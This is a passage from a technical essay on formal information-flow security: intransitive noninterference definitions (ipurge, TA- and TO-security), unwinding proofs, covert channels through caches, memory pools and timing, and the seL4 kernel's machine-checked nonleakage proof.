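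Suppose ipurge keeps the next action a, and let β be the rest of the sequence and v any domain in sources(β, u). If dom(a) may influence v, then dom(a) is among the current sources. The copies therefore look the same to both v and dom(a), and weak step consistency ensures they still look the same to v after a. If dom(a) may not influence v, local respect ensures a changes nothing v can see in either copy.

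If ipurge deletes a, then dom(a) is not allowed to influence any domain in sources(β, u). Only the first copy performs a, and by local respect this does not change what any of those domains can observe. At the end of the sequence, u is the only source left, and what it can observe is the same in both copies. By output consistency, u then gets the same result in both.

Because earlier attempts had gone wrong, Rushby also checked the theorem by machine, using a verification system called EHDM.

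The theorem also makes access rules more useful. Rushby's conditions for transitive policies require that v be able to observe everything u can observe whenever u ⇝ v. In the controller, Crypto could then read everything Red reads, and Black could read everything Crypto reads, so Black could read everything Red reads. Weak step consistency let Rushby drop that condition and keep the others. Under the remaining conditions, Red may write to locations that Crypto reads, and Crypto may write to locations that Black reads, but Red may not write to any location that Black reads.

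### The dispute with Haigh and Young

Rushby accepted Haigh and Young's definition of security but rejected their unwinding theorem. They had kept ordinary step consistency and instead changed local respect, requiring that an action leave u's view unchanged whenever the action is "purgeable" with respect to u. But whether an action is purgeable depends on the sequence of actions that follows it, which their condition did not specify. Rushby therefore had to guess what the condition meant, and he argued that no interpretation would work.

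His example has four domains, U, V, W and X. U and V may influence W, and W may influence X, but neither U nor V may influence X directly. The machine has three registers, u, v and x, all starting at 0, and each domain has one action:

- U sets u to 1;
- V sets v to 2;
- W sets x to u + v;
- X outputs x.

If U, V and W act in that order, X reads 3. If the order is U, W, V, then X reads 1, because W has not acted since V did. The machine obeys the policy. In an insecure variant, X outputs u + v directly. If U acts alone, X reads 1, but ipurge deletes U's action and the purged run gives 0.

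Under Rushby's theorem, U's view is the register u, V's is v, X's is x, and W's is u and v. W's action makes x depend only on registers in W's view, so weak step consistency holds. The other two conditions also hold. The insecure variant fails with these views because X's output depends on registers outside X's view. Adding u and v to X's view doesn't fix this, because U's action would then change a register in X's view.

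Haigh and Young's theorem does not apply to the secure machine if X's view is limited to x. The states u = 0, v = 0, x = 0 and u = 1, v = 0, x = 0 look the same to X, but W's action sets x to 0 in one and to 1 in the other, which breaks ordinary step consistency. To avoid this, X's view would have to include u and v. Haigh and Young's altered version of local respect would then have to let U and V change X's view, and Rushby could not see how a condition that allowed this would still rule out the insecure variant.

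The two sides had used slightly different kinds of machine, so Rushby switched his to match theirs and reran the computer-checked proofs. His unwinding theorem still held. He judged that theirs was probably false, or else true of very few systems, but he could not refute it because the meaning of its condition was unclear. The example still shows that ordinary step consistency is the wrong condition when an intermediary combines data that its recipient cannot see.

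### Learning an order that nobody knew

The ipurge definition that Rushby had adopted from Haigh and Young turned out to have a fault of its own. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), van der Meyden repeats a counterexample that he had published the year before. Two secret domains, H1 and H2, each have their own downgrader, D1 and D2, and both downgraders report to L. The policy is H1 ⇝ D1 ⇝ L and H2 ⇝ D2 ⇝ L. Each domain has one action, written in lower case. Compare two sequences:

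- h1, h2, d1, d2
- h2, h1, d1, d2

In both, each secret action comes before the matching downgrader's action, so ipurge for L keeps all four actions in their original order. A machine could record every action and show each domain exactly the actions that ipurge keeps for it. This machine is secure by the ipurge definition, because two sequences with the same ipurge produce the same display. But L can tell from its display whether h1 or h2 came first.

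L should have no way of knowing this. D1 sees H1's actions but not H2's, and D2 sees H2's but not H1's. Even if the two downgraders pooled everything they had seen, they couldn't work out which secret action came first. L is permitted to receive information only from D1 and D2, so it has learned something that neither could have passed on.

van der Meyden's replacement, TA-security (from "transmission of information about actions"), replaces the purged sequence with a record of what each domain could have been told. The record starts empty, and ta(α ∘ a, u) gives u's record after the sequence α followed by the action a:

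- ta(Λ, u) = Λ;
- ta(α ∘ a, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a) if dom(a) ⇝ u;
- ta(α ∘ a, u) = ta(α, u) otherwise.

When a domain that may influence u acts, u's record gains the acting domain's record at that moment and the action itself. The machine is TA-secure if u makes the same observations after any two sequences that give u the same record.

In the counterexample, h1 puts (Λ, Λ, h1) in D1's record and h2 puts (Λ, Λ, h2) in D2's, whichever comes first. When D1 acts, L's record becomes (Λ, (Λ, Λ, h1), d1). When D2 then acts, it becomes

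((Λ, (Λ, Λ, h1), d1), (Λ, Λ, h2), d2).

L's record contains the secret actions and the order in which the downgraders acted. This record is the same for both sequences, so a TA-secure machine must show L the same thing after each. The recording machine shows L different things, so it is not TA-secure.

### What survives of Rushby's proof method

The recording machine satisfies Rushby's definition but not his unwinding conditions. The actions h1, h2 lead to one state, and h2, h1 lead to another. The two states look the same to D1, because H2 may not influence D1 and so h2 doesn't change D1's view in either order. They look the same to D2 by the same reasoning, and to L because neither H1 nor H2 may influence L. When D1 acts, weak step consistency requires that the states still look the same to L, and local respect keeps them the same for D2. When D2 then acts, weak step consistency again requires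 that they look the same to L. L's outputs must therefore match, but the recording machine's don't, so no choice of views can make it satisfy the conditions.

More generally, van der Meyden (2007) explains in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* that any machine that satisfies Rushby's conditions is TA-secure. Earlier proofs that used Rushby's method therefore established more than intended, and the counterexample does not undermine them.

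Conversely, if a machine is TA-secure, suitable views always exist for its "unfolded" version, in which each state is the whole history of actions so far. The unfolded machine gives every domain the same results as the original. But the original may reach the same state by several histories, and it may then have no suitable views of its own. An engineer who cannot complete a proof for a secure machine may therefore have to add some history to the state. In the plain case, Rushby's construction always finds views for a secure machine without unfolding it.

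With a small change to the assumptions about the reference monitor, access rules fit TA-security just as closely. A machine is TA-secure exactly when its unfolded version can be described as a set of storage locations whose observe and alter permissions obey the policy.

TA-security still lets an intermediary pass on information that it has never observed, as when someone forwards an email attachment without opening it. In one of van der Meyden's examples of a TA-secure machine, D's action reveals to L whether H has acted, even though D's own output is always the same and so doesn't reveal this to D. This is undesirable for a downgrader, which is supposed to decide what to release. A stricter definition, TO-security, lets an intermediary transmit only what it has observed.

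TO-security, the stricter definition, is much harder to check. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, shows that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a machine with finitely many states is secure by the plain purge, by ipurge or by TA-security. No algorithm can decide TO-security for all such machines, so anyone who wants that stronger guarantee has to find a proof for the particular system.

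Designers of high-assurance systems now routinely use intransitive policies. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) cites several large projects that have verified them for separation kernels. In the approach known as MILS, the policy is the system's top-level plan, showing which trusted and untrusted components may communicate directly.

Real policies also change, such as when an employee leaves or an administrator revokes a permission. Eggert and van der Meyden found that TA-security then has two distinct definitions, one based on the flows that arrows permit and the other on the flows that missing arrows prohibit. The definitions agree if the policy meets a condition on the information each domain has about the policy's current state, and the unwinding method extends to policies that meet this condition.

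### Roscoe and Goldsmith's objection

Roscoe and Goldsmith criticised the ipurge definition in 1999, in *What Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, after trying without success to use it to reason about downgraders. For example, suppose a top-secret user writes three reports and the Downgrader then releases the first. All three writing actions come before the Downgrader's action, so ipurge for the low user keeps all three. A machine that shows the low user all three reports therefore satisfies the definition. It also satisfies TA-security, because the Downgrader's record contains all three actions and the low user receives the whole record.

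Roscoe and Goldsmith proposed a different definition, using CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side. They require that the events possible next in a domain depend only on past events in the domains that may influence it directly. The meaning of this condition for a state machine depends on how one translates the machine into CSP. Van der Meyden proved that, under one natural translation, the condition is equivalent to plain noninterference applied to a policy that isn't transitive.

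Plain noninterference works for a downgrader, even though the purge deletes everything the top-secret user does, because Roscoe and Goldsmith assume that the name of a release action includes the content released. Releasing "attack at dawn" and releasing "attack at noon" are therefore different actions. The purge removes the top-secret user's actions but keeps the release with its text, so the low user sees the same text whether or not those actions occurred. Van der Meyden considers the assumption very strong. It fits the encryption controller poorly, because the action there is "encrypt whatever is waiting" and the result depends on what Red sent.

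A second translation, using a variant of their condition, gives a definition between TO-security and TA-security in strength. Under it, L may learn whatever D's action reveals to D, even if D does nothing further to pass it on. That might be acceptable if D's role is to audit what leaves H, because D has seen everything that L gets, but not if D is supposed to be able to stop a release.

### What the intermediary may pass on

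The three-reports problem arises because a channel-control policy specifies who may pass information to whom, but not what information or how much. Once an intermediary has acted, ipurge keeps the earlier actions of everyone who may influence that intermediary, so the policy lets the observer learn anything about those actions.

The controller therefore satisfies the policy even if Crypto never encrypts. Red gives Crypto a message, Crypto passes it to Black unchanged, and Black sends it out in plaintext. For the sequence r, c, ipurge deletes nothing, so the test compares a run with itself. The controller also passes if Bypass copies whole messages instead of headers. Rushby acknowledges this in a footnote to his 1992 report, calling it "a separate problem to specify what those components must do".

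Channel control does make that separate problem smaller. In the 1981 design, the software in Red was too large and complex to verify, so the designers had to assume that it might leak information. If the kernel provides only the listed channels, engineers do not have to verify Red and can concentrate on Crypto, a trusted physical device, and on whatever guards the Bypass.

The Bypass is the harder of the two, because it must carry plaintext. A Trojan horse in Red can encode data in any part of the header whose value it can choose. If each header contains a 16-bit packet number that Red picks, the Trojan horse can leak a 128-bit encryption key in eight packets, each of which looks normal.

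Rushby's design therefore put a censor in the Bypass to check that the traffic looked like legitimate headers and not raw user data. He expected a fairly simple censor to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable rate, but did not suggest that it could stop it entirely. For instance, a censor could replace Red's packet numbers with its own, but not the destination address, because the network needs the real one. A Trojan horse with messages for two destinations can still send one bit by choosing which message goes first.

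## How a system can satisfy the policy and still leak

A Trojan horse in Red can hide data in headers because the policy lets headers through. Other leaks occur between domains that the policy separates completely, even on systems with a valid proof of noninterference. The proof covers only the states and outputs in a mathematical model of the system, and Rushby's standard model has no clock or cache unless someone adds them.

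### A shared cache line

Suppose H and L run on one processor and compete for a single cache line. The policy lets L influence H but not the reverse. L's only action, load, reads a number from L's own memory, and the number is always 7. H's only action, touch, fills the line with H's data and returns "done". A load takes 4 cycles if L's data are still in the line, but 200 if H has used the line since L last did, because the data must then come from main memory.

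This machine needs only two states, line = L and line = H, which record whose data the line holds. It starts at line = L. A touch moves it to line = H, and a load moves it back to line = L.

Models usually define the output of load as the value it reads. Then test(α, load) = 7 for every sequence α, with or without H's actions, so the machine is secure. A second version outputs a pair, the value and the number of cycles it took to arrive. The table compares the two versions for a few short sequences.

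| Actions before L's load | After the purge for L | Number, in both runs | Number and cycles, full run | Number and cycles, purged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touch | (none) | 7 | 7, 200 | 7, 4 |
| load, touch | load | 7 | 7, 200 | 7, 4 |
| touch, load | load | 7 | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |

The pairs differ in the first two rows, so the machine is no longer secure. They match in the last row because L's earlier load brought its data back into the line. That load also makes the line ready for another bit, so H can send one bit per round by touching the line or leaving it alone, which is prime-and-probe with a single line.

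When the output is only the number, both states can look the same to L, and all three unwinding conditions hold. When the output includes the cycles, load gives different results in the two states, so output consistency requires them to look different to L. H's touch then changes what L sees, which violates local respect. Step consistency still holds, because touch leads to line = H from either state and load leads to line = L. If the two states are still treated as looking the same to L, output consistency fails instead, so no choice of view satisfies all three conditions.

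Both versions have the same hardware, and H and L can do the same things with it. The versions differ only in the model's definition of an output.

### A pool of memory blocks

A model can also miss the memory trick by leaving refusals out of its outputs. Suppose H and L share a pool of 10 blocks. If a refusal counts as an output, the channel violates noninterference even in a model without a clock, because deleting H's request for 8 blocks changes the answer to L's request for 5.

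Now suppose that the model assumes unlimited memory. The state records how many blocks each domain holds, but every request returns "granted". If L's view is the number of blocks that L holds, all three unwinding conditions hold:

- L's requests always return the same result, so output consistency holds.
- A request by L adds the same number to L's holding in any two states that look the same to L, and a request by H leaves L's holding alone, so step consistency holds.
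- H's requests change only H's holding, so local respect holds.

The proof is correct, but it assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. This assumption is easy to make because a mathematical list or set has no maximum size unless somebody gives it one. When the system runs on hardware with 10 blocks, and H asks for 8 and L asks for 5, the kernel has to do something that the model does not include. It might refuse the request, crash, or make L wait.

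Resource channels therefore expose a flaw in the model, not in the definition of noninterference. Under that definition, the finite pool leaks and the infinite pool does not, and both results are correct. The mistake is to apply the result for the infinite pool to the finite one.

Something similar has happened repeatedly with network protocols. In *Security Science (SecSci)*, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) describe protocols that expert committees analysed for years, agreed were secure and made into standards, but that turned out to be insecure in use. The vulnerabilities had only one thing in common, which was that the analysts' models had left them out. In most cases, the proof of security and the later proof of insecurity were both logically sound but about different things. Pavlovic and Seidel conclude that people should treat a security claim as a scientific theory, which holds until an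 observation contradicts it, rather than as a theorem. That seems right for the claim that a real machine is secure. The theorem about the model remains a theorem, and investigators can still use it to rule out places to look.

### Missing observations, missing state and missing limits

In the cache example, L could measure the cycles, but the model did not include this observation among its outputs. In the pool example, the model recorded every block and reported every answer, but it left out a limit.

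A model can also leave out part of the state, and most models leave out the cache. They follow the instruction set architecture, the published description of what each processor instruction does. It describes registers and memory but mostly omits caches, branch predictors (which guess which way a program will go next) and prefetchers (which fetch data before a program needs it). Buckley and colleagues point out that this hardware exists to make programs faster on average, so a program can detect its presence and contents by measuring its own speed. A program with a precise enough clock can therefore observe state that the architecture hides.

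Fixing one omission may not help if another remains. Suppose an engineer adds cycles to the output of load but leaves the cache line out of the state. The output can depend only on the state and the action, so the model must give load the same time in every run, such as 4 cycles. The model passes the purge test, but it is now wrong about the time as well. The engineer could instead allow load to take "4 or 200 cycles" without specifying which. But the same two times are then possible with or without H, so the model also passes a definition that compares the sets of possible results.

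The pool can have the same problem. If the kernel makes L wait for free blocks instead of refusing its request, L always gets "granted" in the end, but H can send its message through the length of the delay. A model with the limit but no clock would not include this channel.

Some channels that involve time, such as the Unix access-time channel, can be modeled without a clock. The access time is a number stored with the file, and the model includes the command that returns it. As Fine points out, deleting the high-level read changes that number, so the channel violates ordinary noninterference.

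Designers leave things out of a model partly because a complete model of an ordinary computer would fail the test. Fine observes that a system that must behave exactly like Unix cannot avoid the access-time channel, and that most definitions of noninterference only distinguish systems with channels from systems without them. He proposes a definition that applies to two particular processes and the system between them, so that a designer can admit that a channel exists and prove that certain well-behaved processes do not use it. This is useful for a print spooler whose code somebody can inspect, but it does not help Lampson's customer, who has to assume that the program he is running will use every channel it can find.

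### Cutting the channels and proving the rest isolated

The wire-cutting argument for separation kernels also relies on a proof about a different system from the one that would run. It proves that the system with its wires cut is isolated, then infers that the intact system has no forbidden channels. Rushby conceded in 1981 that some readers might find this specious. He thought the inference was safe because the two systems differed only in the names of a few objects, so an engineer could completely understand the consequences.

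In a short 1989 note in *Cipher*, a newsletter of the IEEE's technical committee on security and privacy, Jeremy Jacob pointed out that a permitted channel can also carry hidden communication. When the engineer cuts the channel to prove isolation, the hidden communication is cut too, so the proof succeeds whether or not there was any. Jacob (1990) returned to the subject in *Separability and the detection of hidden channels*.

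In Sun and colleagues' simplified kernel, a full message queue let one thread signal another. If Red sends messages to Crypto through a queue of that kind, Crypto can signal back to Red, which the policy forbids.

Cutting the queue replaces it with two objects, X1 for Red to fill and X2 for Crypto to read. Crypto no longer removes anything from X1, so whether X1 is full depends only on Red. The two parts are isolated and the proof succeeds, but the conclusion that the uncut system has only the permitted flow from Red to Crypto is false.

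The unwinding conditions detect this leak if the engineer applies them to the uncut system. Red gets a different answer when the queue is full, so output consistency makes fullness part of Red's view. Crypto changes that view when it removes a message from a full queue, which violates local respect. The conditions do not detect extra data that Red hides in its messages to Crypto, because the policy allows that flow.

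### Deleting an action deletes the time it took

Once the model includes a clock, a machine can fail the test even if H's actions do nothing and the two domains share only the processor. Suppose that each of H's actions takes 10 cycles and that L has an action, time, which returns the number of cycles since the machine started. After three actions by H, time returns 30. The purge deletes those actions and their 30 cycles, so time returns 0 in the purged run and the machine fails the test.

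The same difficulty appears in the unwinding conditions. L can read the clock, so the clock must be part of L's view. Every action by H moves the clock forward and so violates local respect. Likewise, Rushby's 1981 conditions for a separation kernel require an operation performed for Red to leave Black's view unchanged, so Black's view cannot include a clock that ticks while Red is running.

One remedy is to replace H's actions instead of deleting them. Divide time into equal slots, let each action occupy one slot, and let idle be an action that does nothing for one slot. Then replace the purge with a function that could be called mask:

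- mask(Λ, v) = Λ;
- mask(a ∘ α, v) = a ∘ mask(α, v) if dom(a) ⇝ v, and idle ∘ mask(α, v) otherwise.

The machine is secure if test(α, a) = test(mask(α, dom(a)), a) for every α and a. With slots of 10 cycles, L now reads 30 in both runs of the clock example. If the slots are long enough for the slowest load, the cache line still fails this condition, as it should. L's load takes 200 cycles after a touch and 4 after an idle slot.

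Local respect has to change to match. If dom(a) may not influence u, the new condition is

step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(s, idle).

H's action may let time pass, but afterwards the machine must look the same to L as if H had idled for the same length of time. The unwinding proof then works much as before. When one copy of the machine performs a and the other idles, the copies still look the same to u because of the new condition and step consistency, which must now hold for idle too.

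This remedy has a gap if H can choose how long to keep the processor. Suppose H runs for one slot to send a 0 or three slots to send a 1, then hands over to L. The mask keeps the number of slots the same, so L's clock readings are the same with and without the mask, and the machine passes. But L can tell from the clock which message H sent. The separation kernel built in Malvern let each part run until it gave up the processor, so any part with a clock could have received messages this way.

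A fixed schedule closes the gap by starting L's turns at times the designer sets in advance. If H finishes early, the processor sits idle until H's turn is over, so the time H does not need is wasted. The seL4 kernel's information-flow proofs assume a schedule of this kind, with a fixed time slice for each domain in rotation. The switch from H to L must also take the same time regardless of what H has done, which is one reason time protection uses flushing and padding.

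### Noninterference with clocks

Noninterference can therefore be stated for timed systems, and researchers have done so in several forms, many of which use timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite graph of locations joined by edges, together with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Each edge carries an action. It may also have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold before the machine can take the edge, and it may reset some clocks to zero. Time passes only while the machine waits in a location, so deleting H's edges leaves the clocks running and avoids the problem with the purge.

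*Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (Arcile and André, 2022) reviews roughly a hundred works in this area. In the definition closest to the original one, L sees a list of its own actions with the time of each. The system is secure if exactly the same timed lists are possible when H's actions happen but are hidden from L as when they are removed from the system.

Adding timing to a secure system can make it insecure, as Gardey and colleagues showed in 2007. Arcile and André adapt an example in which L's action can happen either directly or after a secret action by H. Without clocks, L sees the same action in both cases and learns nothing. But with certain guards on the edges, L's action can happen at some times only if H has acted first. If it happens at one of those times, such as 1.5, an observer who knows the design can deduce that H has acted. With different guards,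 the system remains secure.

How fast H can act may also matter. In another of the survey's examples, L sees an action l₁ at time 5 if H does nothing. H's action resets a clock, and if H performs it twice, two time units apart, L can see a different action, l₂, at time 4. If H must wait at least three time units between actions, L can see only l₁ at time 5, and the system is secure. Focardi and colleagues found a limit of this kind in 2001 when they modelled an attack in which a malicious website uses timing and the browser's cache to learn whether someone has visited another site. The attack worked only if the user's requests came less than a certain time apart.

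A model that includes exact times may still miss a leak. Lanotte and colleagues describe a system in which L's action happens at time 3 or time 4. If H does nothing, each time has a probability of one half. If H acts, the probabilities become nine tenths and one tenth. The possible times are the same in both cases, so the system passes a definition that compares only what can happen. But an observer who watches many runs can tell whether H has been acting. The leak shows up only in a model with both time and probability. This is a concern for real hardware, where measurements are noisy and receivers routinely average many of them.

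Checking the timed definitions is hard. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of timed automata, whether they allow the same timed lists, so no algorithm can decide the main definition for every system. Researchers have found several ways to make the problem decidable:

- A stricter definition requires that the version without H's actions be able to match the other version step by step, at the same times. An algorithm can check this, and any system that passes also satisfies the main definition. Some secure systems fail it.
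- Another definition compares only the locations that the machine can reach with and without H's actions. An algorithm can check this too, but a system can pass even if H changes the timing of L's actions.
- Benattar and colleagues showed in 2015 that the main definition is decidable if the version without H's actions is deterministic, meaning that each timed list can arise in only one way.
- Ammar and colleagues obtained a decidable version of a related property, opacity, by limiting the time covered. A system is opaque if an observer cannot deduce that it has entered a secret location. Without a time limit, Cassez had shown that opacity is undecidable even for a restricted class of timed automata.

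For an engineer, the step-by-step definition looks the most useful of these, because passing it proves the system secure and failing it means, at worst, some redesign. Undecidability does not prevent her from proving a particular system secure. But the examples that Arcile and André report for these checks are small, such as a simplified aircraft controller and a protocol that stops two processes from using a resource at once. A modern processor is much larger, and the engineer would first have to work out what times to put on the edges.

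### Timing models of real processors

The cache-line proof needed two numbers, 4 and 200, and a rule for when each applies. For a real processor, an engineer would need such a rule for every instruction in every hardware state, and the instruction set architecture does not supply it. Buckley and colleagues explain that the architecture, which is a contract between hardware and software, deliberately leaves out internal details so that the same program can run on many processors and manufacturers can redesign them to be faster. If the contract fixed the time of every load, a manufacturer could not improve the cache without violating the contract.

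The missing details affect even the order of events. Many processors execute instructions out of order, which changes the sequence in which a program reads and writes memory. When a cache set is full, the processor's rule for choosing which line to discard also affects which later reads are fast. An engineer does not know the exact sequence of memory accesses, so she cannot compare it between two runs. Buckley and colleagues call this the unknown-trace problem, and they add that even a complete hardware model would be far too complex for formal reasoning.

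Measurement does not fill the gap, because a test covers only the states the tester produced. An upper limit on each instruction's time is easier to get, and real-time engineers rely on such limits, but it is not enough either. L's load can take at most 200 cycles whether or not H has touched the line, and still take longer in one case than in the other. The limit helps only if the system also delays every faster result until 200 cycles have passed, which would remove the cache's speed benefit.

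## From model to code in the seL4 proof

An engineer can still prove noninterference for a model that omits exact times, which rules out channels that a receiver reads from values. But the machine runs a kernel written in a language such as C, and that code can leak even if it faithfully follows a secure specification.

### How refinement can let a secret out

A kernel's code is usually too complicated to check directly against a definition of security. Engineers instead write a shorter specification, prove that it is secure, and then prove refinement, which means that the code does only what the specification allows. Refinement is enough to guarantee many properties of the code. For example, if the specification forbids overwriting a file without permission, the code never does it.

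Refinement doesn't always preserve secrecy. Suppose L has an action, random, and the specification requires only that it return an integer. H has entered a secret integer, h. Under the specification, L could get any integer whether h is 2 or 3, so L learns nothing about h from the result. A programmer then implements random by returning h. The refinement proof succeeds because h is an integer, but L can now read the secret.

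Refinement removes possible behaviours. A rule about single runs, such as a ban on crashing, still holds afterwards, because the code can't do anything that the specification never does. Noninterference may not hold, because it compares runs with each other. Under the specification, L's possible results are the same whatever h is, but the code allows only 2 when h is 2 and only 3 when h is 3. *Granite* (2026), which presents a method for verifying processor designs, gives this as the reason a proof of functional correctness does not generally establish confidentiality.

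Programmers have to make choices that the specification leaves open, and those choices can unintentionally leak secrets. For example, a specification might let the kernel put a new object at any free address. If the code always takes the next free address and the kernel shows it to L, L can work out how much memory H has used.

### Definitions for nondeterministic systems

Rushby's definition gives each action exactly one output, so it cannot express a specification such as "any integer". Researchers proposed other definitions for systems in which an action can have several possible outputs, and McLean (1990) criticised two of them in *Security Models and Information Flow*.

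Sutherland's nondeducibility requires that L never be able to rule out anything H might have done. Let H stand for a sequence of inputs by the high-level user, and L for a sequence of everything the low-level user enters and sees. The system is secure if, for every H and L,

p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0 together imply p(H | L) > 0.

McLean objected that this condition is symmetrical. If L's observations can never rule out an input by H, then H's inputs can never rule out an observation by L, so the definition does not distinguish flow from H to L from flow from L to H. In his example, a low-level user picks a number, the system shows it to a high-level user, and the high-level user must pick a different one. Information flows only upward, which the policy allows, but the system fails the condition because anyone who knows the low-level user's number also knows one number that the high-level user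 did not pick.

The definition also ignores probabilities, so a system that shows L the secret 99 per cent of the time, and a random number otherwise, would pass. McLean's own alternative, which uses probabilities and the order of events, requires that H's past values add nothing to what L's past values already predict about L's next value. However, a correlation is not always a leak. Some systems write data to a secret audit file before writing the same data to a low-level file, so the low-level value always matches an earlier secret one, although L's own command caused both. McLean thought his definition could handle this example, but left open whether it could handle more elaborate ones.

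McCullough's generalised noninterference extends the idea of purging. For any possible run and any insertion or deletion of H's inputs, there must be another possible run that contains the altered inputs and looks the same to L, though H's outputs may differ. Like nondeducibility, it protects only H's inputs. McLean pointed out that if a key generator turns low-level seeds into secret keys, a channel that repeats every key to L would violate neither plain nor generalised noninterference, because the system has no high-level input.

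Generalised noninterference can also fail when two secure systems are joined. Suppose a device picks a random bit r and shows it to H. H then enters a bit h, and the device shows L the bit r if h is 0 and the opposite bit if h is 1. Whatever H enters, L could see either bit, depending on r, so the device is secure by this definition. Now suppose the device is connected to a program that holds a secret bit m, reads r, and enters 0 if m equals r and 1 if not. The program is also secure on its own, since it has no contact with L, but when the two are joined, L always receives m.

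According to McLean, McCullough gave up generalised noninterference for a stronger property, restrictiveness, because of this failure under composition. The failure is serious for a kernel because the program in the example is the sort of Trojan that a designer has to assume is present.

Neither nondeducibility nor generalised noninterference solves the refinement problem. The specification of random satisfies both, and the code that returns h satisfies neither.

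### Nonleakage

seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides threads, memory management, message passing and little else. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, reported the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose kernel of this kind. They assumed that every program running on the kernel is malicious, that the programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows all the code and the configuration.

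Their property is an intransitive version of nonleakage, the variant of noninterference that compares runs from two starting states. Let sources(n, s, p) be the domains that the policy allows to influence domain p during the next n steps from state s, directly or through others. Nonleakage requires the following for all reachable states s and t, every n and every p:

if s and t look the same to the scheduler and to every domain in sources(n, s, p), then every state that the system can reach from s in n steps looks the same to p as every state that it can reach from t in n steps.

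The property survives refinement because it must hold for every pair of the specification's runs. The code's possible steps are among the specification's, so the property also holds for every pair of the code's runs. Suppose s and t are the same state. If random can return 5 or 9 from that state, the two resulting states look different to L, and the specification itself fails. A specification therefore passes only if it settles every choice that a user can see.

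Forbidding visible choices in the specification rules out some harmless systems, including one that returns truly random numbers. Murray and colleagues needed this restriction to reason about the specification, because a programmer can always write code that bases such a choice on a secret.

The policy in the seL4 proof comes from the access rights that each domain holds. In seL4, a program can use a kernel object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that also specifies what the holder may do with the object. Suppose domain 2 may read a page of domain 1's memory, and domain 1 may send notifications to domain 2. Domain 2 can then learn about both domains' data, while domain 1 can learn only about its own. A domain u may influence a domain v, written u ⇝ v, if u can change anything that v can learn about. So 1 ⇝ 2, because domain 1 can change its own page, but domain 2 may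 not influence domain 1, because it can change nothing of domain 1's.

The scheduler, which decides which domain runs next, counts as a separate domain. It may influence every other domain, but none may influence it, because any domain could then reach any other through the scheduler.

### Why not purge?

The proof uses nonleakage rather than purging because of the schedule. seL4's original scheduler ran whichever thread had the highest priority, which did not isolate domains from each other. For the proof, the team added a fixed rotation in which domains take turns. During its turn, a domain can schedule its own threads freely.

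This schedule is public, so L always knows how many turns H has had. A purge would delete those turns, and so forbid L from learning their number. Nonleakage instead compares runs with the same number of steps and requires that L learn nothing about H's data. In this model, the state records what H did during its turn, so H's choices remain protected.

The new scheduler also helps with time, which the model represents coarsely. The kernel ignores interrupts while it is working, except at certain points in long system calls, where it checks for them. The model represents future interrupts as an endless list that records whether one has arrived at each check. Every check moves the kernel one place along the list. A long call by H makes more checks than a short one, so the kernel's place in the list could reveal what H asked for.

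On the real machine, L cannot learn anything about this until a timer interrupt starts its next turn. Murray and colleagues therefore merged everything a domain does between two timer interrupts into one large step. At the end of that step, the kernel's place in the list is always at the next timer interrupt, whatever the domain did. L may count timer interrupts, but the model contains no finer measure of time.

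### Proving single steps

The proof of nonleakage uses an unwinding condition on single steps. Let run be the domain whose turn it is. For every domain p and all reachable states s and t:

if s ~ₚ t, the states look the same to the scheduler, and either run may not influence p or s ~_run t, then every next state of s looks the same to p as every next state of t.

This condition takes the place of both weak step consistency and local respect in Rushby's work. What p can observe after a step can depend only on what p and the scheduler could observe before it. If the running domain is allowed to influence p, it can also depend on that domain's data.

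For the second possibility, the team could reuse a 2011 proof by Sewell and colleagues that a running program changes only what its capabilities allow. If H has no authority over anything L can see, H's turn does not change what L sees.

Most of the effort went into cases where influence is allowed. The team had to show that each system call reads only information that the kernel may reveal to the caller. Messages between domains were among the hardest cases. When domain 1 notifies domain 2, the kernel has to check whether a thread in domain 2 is waiting, but the result must not be visible to domain 1. The proof therefore covers every possible state of the object that carries the notification and shows that the effects visible to domain 1 are the same in each.

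The proof also had to cover switches between domains. Threads take turns using one page of memory, which the kernel rewrites for each thread before it runs. If the kernel left any of H's data there, L could read it at the start of its turn. The team proved that none of H's data remains on the page or in the processor registers that the kernel saves and restores.

### From the specification to 8,830 lines of C

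The team proved all of this about an abstract specification of 4,970 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. An earlier refinement proof, which Klein and colleagues reported in 2009, connected that specification to the kernel's C code. Because refinement preserves nonleakage, the security result applies to all 8,830 lines of C without a second proof for each function.

Security proofs for earlier kernels did not extend to the code. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system, had a machine-checked proof of information-flow security, but the proof covered a detailed model written by hand, and only a careful informal argument connected that model to the code. The proof could therefore have missed a leak that a programmer introduced while translating the design into C, or while changing the code later without updating the model.

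The refinement step also rules out some channels that do not appear in the specification. For example, the specification does not describe the raw memory in which the C code stores the kernel's objects. If that memory can affect what a user sees, the specification has to allow more than one visible result, and it then fails nonleakage. Murray and colleagues found several such cases in the kernel, even though its functional correctness had already been proved. Each was a possible covert channel of the same kind as random. They added detail to the specification so that it no longer allowed multiple results in these cases, then repaired the refinement proof to match.

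The whole project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work:

- about 2 to add the new scheduler;
- about 23 to make the specification more deterministic;
- about 26 to prove information-flow security.

The security proof came to 27,756 lines. The original refinement proof had taken about 25 person-years, and the team estimated that proving security directly about the C code would have taken even longer. Almost half of the new work went into the refinement problem, but this still took much less effort than a direct proof would have.

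### Channels that the proof exposed

The team found features that domains could use to communicate against the policy, but no leak that forced them to repair the kernel's code. Apart from changing the scheduler, they made only one minor change, which simplified the verification.

Object deletion was one such channel, and it surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it. If H and L both hold a capability to the same object, L's deletion destroys the object only if H has already deleted its own capability. H can therefore send L a bit by deleting its capability or keeping it.

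The team closed this channel through configuration. Before the system starts, the person setting it up puts an extra copy of every capability that crosses a domain boundary into a container that nobody can open. L's capability is then never the last one, so deleting it has the same effect whatever H has done. The drawback is that nobody can remove a communication channel between domains while the system is running.

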